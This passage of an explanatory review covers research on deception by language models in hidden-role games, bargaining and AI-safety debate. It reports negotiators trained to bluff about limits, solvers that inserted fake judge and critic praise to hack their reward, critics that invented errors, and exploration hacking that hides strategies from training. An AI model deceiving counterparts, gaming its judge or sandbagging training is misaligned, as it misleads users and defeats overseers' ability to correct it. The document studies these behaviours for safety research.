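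Ying and colleagues also tested strategies that agents had developed in one scenario on nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all nine with the deceptive strategies, while Qwen won six of the nine (67%) with the honest ones. They conclude that deception is a transferable skill and honesty a fragile one, but a gap between six wins and nine could easily be chance. Agents using either kind of strategy did far better than unrevised agents, which won 11 to 22%.

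Lessons that agents write for themselves don't always help. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) added a Jester to a game about finding hidden werewolves. The Jester traditionally wins by getting voted out. Learning between games helped Meta's Llama and hurt OpenAI's GPT-4.1, although each result comes from only ten games. Where learning helped, it did so partly by matching the Jester's tactics to the particular model judging it.

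### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, a term from evolutionary biology. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once nearly everyone uses S. Let E(A, B) be the average payoff from playing A against B. Then S is stable if every alternative M satisfies

E(S, S) > E(M, S)

or, where those two payoffs are equal, E(S, M) > E(M, M).

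Suppose two bidders compete for a contract worth V, a liar beats an honest bidder with probability w, and bidders of the same kind each win half the time. Lying costs c, including any expected penalty. In a population of liars, a liar earns V/2 − c and a rare honest bidder earns (1 − w)V. Lying is therefore stable if

c < (w − ½)V

and honesty is stable if c is greater than that. If a liar wins 70% of the time and the contract is worth $1,000, lying is stable as long as it costs less than $200. A client that believes every promise keeps w high, so if lying costs little, its stability follows almost by assumption. A client that learned from actual deliveries would push w towards one half, where honesty is stable if lying costs anything at all.

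A single revision by one bidder can't show that a strategy is stable. To test stability, researchers would need to let both sides revise many times, add a few honest bidders to a population of liars, and see whether the honest bidders die out. If anything, the honest-advice result counts against the claim of stability. Two copies of the unrevised rival, a habitual liar, would each win half the time on average, but the revised Gemini beat it in every contest. Taken literally, this means the original deceptive strategy was not stable, although the strategy that beat it was also deceptive.

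### Bargaining for profit

Researchers saw learned deception in bargaining before today's language models existed. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to divide a set of items that each side valued differently, and rewarded each agent based on the value of the items it received. Without being programmed to do so, some agents learned to feign interest in an item they didn't want so that they could concede it later.

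In 2022, Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. A planning system chose the moves, and a language model wrote messages to go with them. Meta tried to keep the messages honest, but critics later found games in which Cicero broke its promises. The language model had learned to write messages from human games, so Cicero is weak evidence about how rewarding a model for winning affects what it says.

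More recent work trains language models directly on the money they make. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller haggled over goods such as rice and soap. Each had a private limit, the highest price it would pay or the lowest it would accept. In some versions, one side also knew the other's limit. GPT-5.2 rated how honest the better-informed side was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 1 for misleading but technically true claims.

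Five untrained models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they had the extra information. In one case, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. The informed side captured only 28 to 42% of the available gains, apparently because it made concessions towards the ambitious opening offers of its uninformed counterpart. An honest informed agent might have done even worse, so the result doesn't show that misleading claims backfired.

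Reinforcement learning on an agent's own profit then made the bargainers stronger and less honest, a result that Miceli-Barone and colleagues replicated across several training configurations. When buyer and seller trained together, prices came to favour the seller, and the two sides' combined gains fell below those of untrained agents. Any completed deal in this game yields the full combined gains, so the lower total means that more negotiations failed.

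This is better evidence for the fifth prediction than the bidding study, because training changed the model's weights and the reward was a calculated profit, which the agent could not raise by flattering a judge. It is not evidence that rivalry matters, because the agent earned nothing extra for doing better than its counterpart. Its reward was closer to a commission than to a tournament prize.

An agent can bargain hard without lying. Before reinforcement learning, the buyer in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) opened at 96% of its private limit and revealed the limit or its budget in 62% of opening messages. After training, it opened at 36% of the limit. Keeping a limit secret is ordinary negotiation, and a low offer isn't a factual claim.

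The line is easy to cross, however. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with the reward

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, P the agreed price and C the seller's cost. Walking away earns zero, and an offer above the budget earns −1. False statements carry no penalty. The buyer learned to open with very low offers, went through a phase in which many negotiations collapsed, and then became more persuasive. Liu and colleagues track prices and completed deals, which can't reveal whether the persuasion was truthful. The paper's own illustration of a valid turn contains a bluff: the buyer privately notes a budget of $50 and then tells the seller it can only pay $35.

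### Training in hidden-role games

In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players are secretly werewolves. They know one another and kill a villager each night. By day, everyone talks and votes on whom to eliminate. Avalon and Among Us also set a hidden minority against an uninformed majority. Because the minority has to deceive to win, the important questions are how training changes the deception and whether the majority gets better at detecting it.

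*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of both. The researchers first trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to imitate the winning turns of stronger models, then used reinforcement learning to train it in three games. Apart from a penalty for unreadable output, the reward depended only on whether the model's side won. The model played one seat alongside frozen copies of itself, against Google's larger Gemma-3-27B. It played each starting position eight times, and training favoured whatever it did in the games it won.

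The table shows the model's performance when it controlled a whole team, averaged over the three games it was trained on and three it was not. The last two rows give the share of the hidden side's speeches that contained each kind of lie.

| Measure | After imitation | After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | After 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority wins, training opponent | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
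| Majority wins, new opponent | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |
| Hidden side wins, training opponent | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Hidden side wins, new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |
| Accusing a player it knows is innocent | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Stating some other known falsehood | 13% | 8% | 7% |

The hidden side gained more than the majority did against the opponent it had trained with, but its gain vanished against a new opponent, while the majority's carried over almost completely. He et al. suggest that learned deception adapts to a particular opponent.

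Part of the majority's improvement came from honesty. In Werewolf, one villager, the Seer, learns another player's true side each night. Trained Seers shared what they had found in 63% of speeches, up from 35%, and villagers increasingly voted together. The coordination could be crude. In one game, three villagers repeated the Seer's speech word for word, including one whose copied speech warned that other players were pushing to target her. Villagers can therefore vote better without getting better at detecting lies.

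The last two rows bear on the second prediction. Players can use the record of votes and deaths to disprove a false statement about what happened in the game, but not to disprove a suspicion. Training moved the hidden side away from claims that others could check and towards accusations they couldn't. The threat of exposure seems to have changed the form of the deception more than its amount. A werewolf that accuses a villager is also lying, because the accusation contradicts its own information. The row for other falsehoods also leaves out the game Undercover, where the hidden player copied the majority's description of a secret word in half of its speeches after 180 steps.

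Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured lie detection more directly in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They gave models part of a game transcript and rewarded correct guesses about who was on which side. In Avalon, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 55% to 78%, and four other models improved in at least one of the two games tested. Rewarding only the final result was much less reliable. In Werewolf, for example, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 during training and ended near 0.38.

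When Zhang and colleagues assigned the model one fixed role in Avalon and rewarded only wins, just one of four roles improved steadily. That role was the Assassin, an evil player who can win at the end by identifying Merlin, the good player who secretly knows who is evil. The trained Assassin said less during the game and focused on that final guess. It improved by reading other players, with no sign that it had learned to lie better.

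Directly rewarding models for misleading the group did make them better at it, but the gain varied by model. Zhang and colleagues trained a Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and tries to protect it, to turn the other players' votes against someone else. Its success improved by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B but by only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the good side for working out players' roles and steering votes, and the trained side won 72 to 96% of its games against nine different opponent models. They did not run the equivalent test for a trained evil side, so the finding that deception fails to carry over to new opponents comes from He and colleagues, who trained against only one opponent.

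Other projects had similar results on detection. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) trained Werewolf players partly on expert games, and its largest model voted for werewolves more accurately than the other players tested, including humans. Sarkar and colleagues (2025), cited by He and colleagues, used a game based on Among Us and rewarded agents for messages that influenced other agents. Such a reward can teach players to share evidence or to mislead, depending on their role.

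### Self-play

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, had a single Qwen3-4B model play every seat in Werewolf, so werewolves and villagers learned together. Winning players received a reward of 1, reduced by 25% if they had left the game early, and losing players received 0. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

Jiang and colleagues also found that werewolves who survived had hidden their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those voted out. Surviving werewolves also manipulated votes more often (43% against 26%). These figures compare successful players with unsuccessful ones, not the model before and after training, so they suggest that deception helped werewolves win, one of the conditions for the fifth prediction, but not that training increased deception. Villagers who survived were also better at recognising deception than those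 who didn't (51% against 34%).

The method was unstable. Training failed without a filter that removed rewards from incoherent or badly formatted turns, because one side always wins, even when everyone plays badly. He and colleagues also tried self-play, which kept pace with their main method for 40 steps and then collapsed into endless text near step 90.

*SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by having them play against copies of themselves in tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. It reports improvements of up to 10% across eight reasoning benchmarks. These scores don't measure honesty, or whether the copies learned to ignore each other's claims. Theory predicts that players in a zero-sum game will ignore claims they can't verify.

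### How untrained models deceive in games

When models deceive, they are often vague rather than outright false. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us in which Llama 3.2 played every role. In the game, a minority of players are impostors, who kill crewmates and then take part in meetings about who is responsible. Of the statements that a classifier labelled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation (vague or noncommittal talk) and 2.2% were outright falsehoods.

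None of the forms of deception predicted who won. Impostors won most games anyway, especially when there were more of them, so deceptive talk had limited room to improve their results. It also isn't clear how well the classifier could distinguish evasion from the ordinary vagueness of a weak model. About 98% of statements in the meetings were directives, such as a suggestion to check a room.

The impostors equivocated more in games where the group ejected more players (a correlation of about 0.56). Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to social pressure, which would fit the fourth prediction, that agents in a weak position lie more. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, which give impostors more chances to equivocate. The bidding study can't show whether weaker agents lie more either, because both bidders in its printed scenario fall short of what the client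 wants. A proper test would compare strong and weak bidders in otherwise identical contests.

Agents don't always equivocate. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of Among Us in the video game Minecraft, where agents see and move as well as talk. As impostors, some of the most successful models relied on false alibis and counter-accusations, while others mainly behaved like innocent crewmates, for instance by pretending to do their tasks. Impostors' actions distinguished winners from losers more clearly than their statements did, so an audit of the conversation alone would miss much of the deception.

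Evil players in Avalon can also deceive through their actions, by letting early missions succeed to earn trust and then sabotaging later ones. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) found this tactic in 9 of 12 games when GPT-5.1 reasoned at medium or high effort, but in none of the experiment's 6 low-effort games. It appeared in 36% of another 76 low-effort games, so the true difference is probably smaller than the small experiment suggests.

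Ellawela also let agents keep notes on one another over 50 games. The two agents with the best reputations joined approved missions about 46% more often than the two with the worst. But reputation offers little protection in Avalon, because each game assigns roles at random. One agent warned the others that relying on past games could be a trap. Reputation might discourage lying in a market, where a contractor who misses one deadline may well miss the next.

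Models may even hide their roles better than people do. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo to find the two mafia members in transcripts of Mafia. It identified at least one of them in 52% of its attempts on games played by GPT-4o and 59% on games played by humans. The comparison covers only 35 GPT-4o games and 28 human games. The models also wrote about 110 words per message and the humans 6, so the gap may have little to do with skill at lying.

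### Does deception learned in games carry over?

Lying in a game that allows it is weak evidence that an agent is dishonest elsewhere. An agent playing a werewolf fails at its task if it admits its role, and the other players agreed to a game in which someone would lie to them. Bluffing can also be part of optimal play. In Kuhn poker, a player with the worst card should sometimes bet as if the card were good. An opponent who knows this calls often enough that the bluff earns no more on average than giving up the hand.

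Some deceptive skills also depend on the structure of the game. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) examines a system for hidden-role games that chooses its actions to manipulate other players' estimates of who has which role. The paper concludes that the system couldn't deceive anyone outside such games, since it needs a fixed set of players, identifiable roles and opponents who reason about probabilities. That argument is much less reassuring for a language model, which uses the same weights to play a hidden-role game as it does for other tasks, such as answering customers.

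There is some evidence that deception in games and other dishonesty share a cause within a model. *Four Bridges* (2026) measures deception in a multi-agent game whose instructions never ask for it. Two methods for making models more honest, developed in settings where models report on themselves, also reduced deception in this game. One of them adds a pattern associated with honesty to the model's internal activity, and deception by Qwen3.6-27B fell steadily as the researchers strengthened the pattern. Dishonesty learned in a game might likewise carry over to other settings.

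He and colleagues tested this by giving their game-trained models 290 conversations from AI-LieDar, a benchmark in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a product's faulty zipper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna played the human and judged the answers. A partial lie here means concealing the bad news or being evasive about it.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
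|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winning turns | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning on wins and losses reduced outright falsehoods by about 16 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 23) between the imitation stage and step 240. Partial lies rose by nearly as much, and the share of truthful answers didn't change significantly, so a test that counted only fabrications would have shown a large improvement in honesty. A similar shift occurred in the games, where the hidden side replaced checkable falsehoods with accusations that nobody could refute.

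The imitation stage complicates the fifth prediction. Copying the winners of deceptive games made the model more truthful outside those games. However, the winning turns came from stronger models, which may have been more candid or coherent. As with Hackenburg and colleagues' dialogues, the source of the winning text seems to matter as well as the fact that it won.

The test can't show that playing deceptive roles caused the shift towards partial lies, because the same model learned to play villagers, who benefit from openness, as well as werewolves. Reinforcement learning also made its behaviour stranger in general, and it took no action on about 4% of its turns in these conversations. He and colleagues could separate the explanations by training one copy only in majority roles and another only in hidden roles for the same number of steps, and giving both the same 290 conversations.

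## Debate in theory: a contest designed to make honesty win

Unlike Werewolf, where one side has to deceive the other to win, debate has rules meant to make the truthful side win, even if the judge knows far less than either debater.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two models see a question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the models learn it through self-play. After training, users can ask a model for its answer without a debate.

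The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. Where the claim holds, lying makes a debater less likely to win, so even a model with no other reason to avoid lying gains nothing from it.

### Why a zero-sum contest can reward honesty

Suppose two models debate where someone should go on holiday, and a judge picks the winner. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each model has a reason to look for flaws the other left out, because finding them wins the debate. The judge hears only one line of argument, but if both models always choose their best reply, the result indicates which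 answer would have survived all the other lines too.

Neither model is assigned a side to defend, as a lawyer would be, so a model that sees the right answer can give it. The opposed rewards are still necessary because if the developer rewarded both models whenever both seemed honest, they could collude by telling consistent lies.

Claims the judge can't check are uninformative even when the debaters have opposed interests, so a debate has to end with something the judge can verify. A variant of an example from Irving and colleagues shows how this can work. The question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six, but one debater, the prover, says seven. The prover must split each disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and the opponent picks which half to dispute.

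| Disputed range | Prover's count | Prover's counts for the halves | Half the opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9 to 16, which has 2 primes |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13 to 16, which has 1 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15 to 16, which has none |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and the prover loses. The counts for the two halves must add up to the disputed total, so if the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. If the prover had said six and counted honestly, the opponent would have had nothing false to dispute. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the first billion numbers takes about 30 rounds.

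Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge only makes quick checks, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Even in the example, the opponent has to know the true count in each half, which takes a very large calculation when the range is long.

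### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that dishonest debaters can exploit this limit. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges and changed the rules as they discovered ways to cheat. For example, some debaters used an ambiguous term and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy for models is cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

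They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step with reasonable effort. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above X, and is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

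Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is hard. They had more trouble with the physics questions, where they could construct obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater finds a related claim that is probably true if the false answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts this claim, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument very likely contains an error, but the debater doesn't need to know where.

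If one step of a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has only a 5% chance of finding it. The judge also can't side with whoever says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument.

Obfuscation also makes lies harder to measure. The debater's answer contradicts the information it has, but each supporting step may still be probable given that information. An auditor who compared every statement with that information might flag only the answer and pass all the steps that made it convincing.

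*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offered a partial solution. Under its rules, an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the judge checks only a few steps. But the debater has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. For a large computer program, this would mean explaining why every piece of the code works.

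### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the short debates but changes who has to find the error. The method was first published in 2025, and a July 2026 revision corrected a mistake in the main theorem.

The prover answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, accounting for how the truth of one depends on the others, instead of looking for a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. This continues until the judge decides the last subclaim.

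In each round, the prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error, and the estimator loses the same amount. Every round but the last tests whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its earlier ones. The last round tests its probabilities against the judge's decision. The prover also starts with a small reward that depends on how probable the estimator considers the prover's answer.

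Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator claims that exactly one is false and assigns each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim at random, claims that 90% is too low and sends it to the judge, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Claiming that 90% is too high also averages zero. The prover therefore gains nothing on average from a flaw that neither side can find, whereas under the older rules such a flaw benefited the liar.

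Honest provers need arguments that don't depend too delicately on any one subclaim. The stability condition makes this precise. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

and a lower ρ means a sturdier argument. For example, a prover might argue that most studies find a drug effective, because two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps and fails when any one of them fails, ρ is 10.

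The theorem protects honest provers and limits the reward dishonest ones can earn. Under the first part, completeness, a prover that can find a stable breakdown and answer all its subclaims can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. Here, d is the depth of the breakdown. Under the second part, soundness, for any prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward at or below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error term. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, but by a limited factor if each step has only a few subclaims.

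These rewards can be very small. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 3, an honest prover that is always right can earn at least 0.0039, and a good estimator can limit the reward to about 0.0031 for one that is right 80% of the time. Training has to detect that difference, and halving the error term quadruples the computation the estimator needs.

Soundness doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by making its argument fragile. But an honest prover can't win if its only argument is fragile. Many mathematical proofs are fragile because a single wrong step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest.

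### Honesty as the best strategy on every question

The prover-estimator guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then chooses its best response. It also holds only on average, so a prover that is right on 99% of questions could still be wrong on the most important ones.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that makes honesty a dominant strategy on each question separately, meaning that it is best whatever the other side does. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the argument is too fragile, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent draws a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the prover has to defend it in the same way. The judge checks the last subclaim.

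If the prover claims that two thirds of the papers on a topic support its conclusion when most don't, at least a quarter of the papers it cites must fail to support it. Checking one cited paper at random therefore exposes a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. If the prover relies on 50 papers out of 99, the opponent wins by pointing out that one bad paper could reverse the majority.

Each run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and a depth of d = 3, that minimum is only 1 in 64, and at that rate it takes about 290 runs to catch a false answer with 99% probability. Checking everything would take far more work, since 99 papers at each of three levels make almost a million final subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it relies only on requested human judgments and has no formula for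 predicting them.

The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If an explicit rule combines the subclaims, an ordinary program could calculate the probabilities and make the draw. The guarantee then comes from the checking, and rivalry adds little. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) goes further and removes the opponent, so a single prover convinces the judge directly. This works if the result can withstand some wrong human judgments or if the judgments follow a particular algebraic structure.

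### What the guarantees assume

All these results assume ideal play, which training may not reach. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to refute lies because they no longer encounter any, so the first debater to lie again wins. Prover-estimator debate also needs an estimator that keeps up with the prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. A dominant strategy should be easier to learn because the best reply doesn't change when the opponent's strategy does.

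The judge also has to answer the final small questions without a bias that debaters can exploit. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a debater can learn to steer towards questions that people reliably get wrong. In the example with 1 chance in 64, lying may reduce the prover's wins in single runs by only 1.6%, so a bias towards the false answer slightly larger than that could make lying the better strategy. Random mistakes also matter if a single loss is enough to reject an answer. An honest prover would survive 290 independent runs only about 5% of the time if the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true subclaims.

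The debaters must also be well matched, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. Self-play helps because both debaters have the same weights. Even then, a losing debater may gamble on a misleading argument, since a narrow loss is scored the same as a heavy one. This fits the fourth prediction, that agents in a weak position lie more. Irving and colleagues suggest that graded scores could discourage this.

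*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to apply these theorems to a trained model. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would have to show that training has come close to the game's equilibrium, that models at this equilibrium rarely give wrong answers, that continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

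The first of these steps could fail in a way that more training might not fix. A model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Its results would stop improving, so training would look finished. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably, and that their sketch can't currently support a strong case for safety. They also define honesty as giving correct answers, and note that a debate about whether a paper contains false claims could miss true statements that subtly mislead.

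### Which lies a rival can expose

The second prediction is that competition adds little lying where a rival can expose it. In debate theory, exposing a lie can depend on two different abilities, having the evidence and finding the error in an argument. The bidders in Ying and colleagues' study lacked the evidence. A debater facing an obfuscated argument may have all the evidence and know that the answer is false, but still be unable to find the error.

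Under the original rules, lies should therefore be hardest to catch in arguments with many steps that all have to be right. They should be easiest to catch when many independent pieces of evidence bear on the answer, because a liar has to misstate many of them and a random check is likely to find a misstatement. Researchers could test this by giving debaters the same questions and varying only whether the evidence forms a chain or a set of independent items.

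Under the newer rules, fragile arguments should lose whether they are true or false. A test of these rules would therefore have to count both the lies the judge accepts and the correct answers the judge rejects, because a protocol can eliminate successful lies by accepting almost nothing.

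## Debate training in practice: when the critic helps and when it misleads

The theory of debate assumes ideal players and a judge whose mistakes nobody can exploit. Trained models and real judges don't meet these assumptions, so only experiments can show whether a critic makes a model more truthful. Most early experiments staged debates between models whose training was already finished. The training runs published in 2026 are more informative because they show what a critic learns to do when it is rewarded for winning.

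### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

The most thorough of these experiments comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model's verdicts supply the reward. The problems had known answers, but the researchers used the answers only to measure progress, to imitate a setting where nobody can check the solutions.

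In the single-player version, a solver of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a solution, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether the final answer is right. In the debate version, a critic reads the solution and writes a short critique, which the judge also sees. The solver and critic share weights and train together, while the judge's weights stay fixed. The judge gives eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share, so six verdicts for the solver give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

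The judge can solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The solver starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it, as a new model might overtake the older model a company uses to train it.

### What the critic changed

In single-player training, the solver's accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to add reassuring comments written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%.

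In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns that letter 8 has been typed, and the problem asks how many typing orders remain possible. The solver answered 128, assuming that letter 9 had yet to arrive and would be typed first. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already or may receive it at any later point. The real judge accepted the solution, which included an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who praised the logic.

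Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient to track how well the judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. In an invented example, 70 of 100 answers are right, and a judge that accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones scores 0.61. If the solver's tricks lead the judge to accept 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.92 and the coefficient falls to 0.29, although the solver is no better at mathematics.

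The coefficient fell steadily in single-player training but stayed stable for much longer with a critic. Accuracy rose more slowly in debate, then stayed close to its peak. The researchers compared these peaks with that of a solver whose reward came from the correct answers:

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
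| Judge who also reads a critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Their summary, that debate recovered 45% of the gap, divides the gain from debate by the gain from using correct answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Given the reported margins of error, this figure could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 75%, and even that range is probably too narrow because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that gets worse with further training is hard to use.

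Skill at exploiting the judge also carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. Solvers trained on correct answers earned much less reward on new problems than on practised ones, but the gap was small for solvers trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

None of these figures measure lying, because a wrong answer can be an honest mistake. The evidence about deception comes from a partly automated reading of the transcripts. In those transcripts, solvers that had trained with a critic no longer impersonated the judge, but they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

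### A solver with instructions to deceive

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the reward could overcome a bad instruction by telling the solver to hide a subtle error in its reasoning and finish with a wrong answer. At first the solver followed the instruction, sometimes clumsily, as when one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started much lower than usual, but training raised it to a similar peak, and the solver eventually ignored the instruction and solved the problems.

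The solver stops lying because wrong answers earn less reward. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, following the instruction to deceive lowers the solver's average reward by 0.6. Training therefore removes the behaviour even though the instruction stays in the prompt. This also happened with a judge and no critic, so the recovery is not evidence for debate in particular. The critic helped later in training by keeping the judge's verdicts more reliable than they were in single-player training.

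Training did not correct a critic with similar instructions. Kenton and colleagues told it to lead a weakened judge to the wrong conclusion, and it invented arithmetic errors throughout training, many of which the judge believed. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against a critic with the normal prompt. The researchers describe the whole exercise as a mild test, since a model that had acquired a deceptive goal in earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

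### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate failed in preliminary runs that set no word limit for the critic. Critiques grew much longer, and the critic won almost every contest because the judge was biased towards long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that current models trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless the developer restricts the players.

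The researchers limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised it for exceeding the limit, but did not restrict its private reasoning. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate. Even a short critique could expose an error. In one problem about minimising an expression, a critic limited to 100 words pointed out that no permitted values could produce the solver's minimum, and the judge correctly rejected the answer. A word limit can keep the critic from overwhelming the judge, but it can also leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

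The reward gives the critic a reason to mislead. The critic earns 1 − r whether the solution is right or wrong, so it earns almost nothing by conceding that a solution is right, but 0.125 by raising a false objection that sways one of the eight verdicts. Late in training, about three quarters of the solutions are right, so the critic usually has no wrong answer to expose and can win verdicts only when the judge makes a mistake. This fits the fourth prediction, that agents in a weak position lie more.

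Instructing the critic to be honest didn't change this. The default prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution. The prosecutor in Wei and colleagues' work similarly stopped following its honesty rules.

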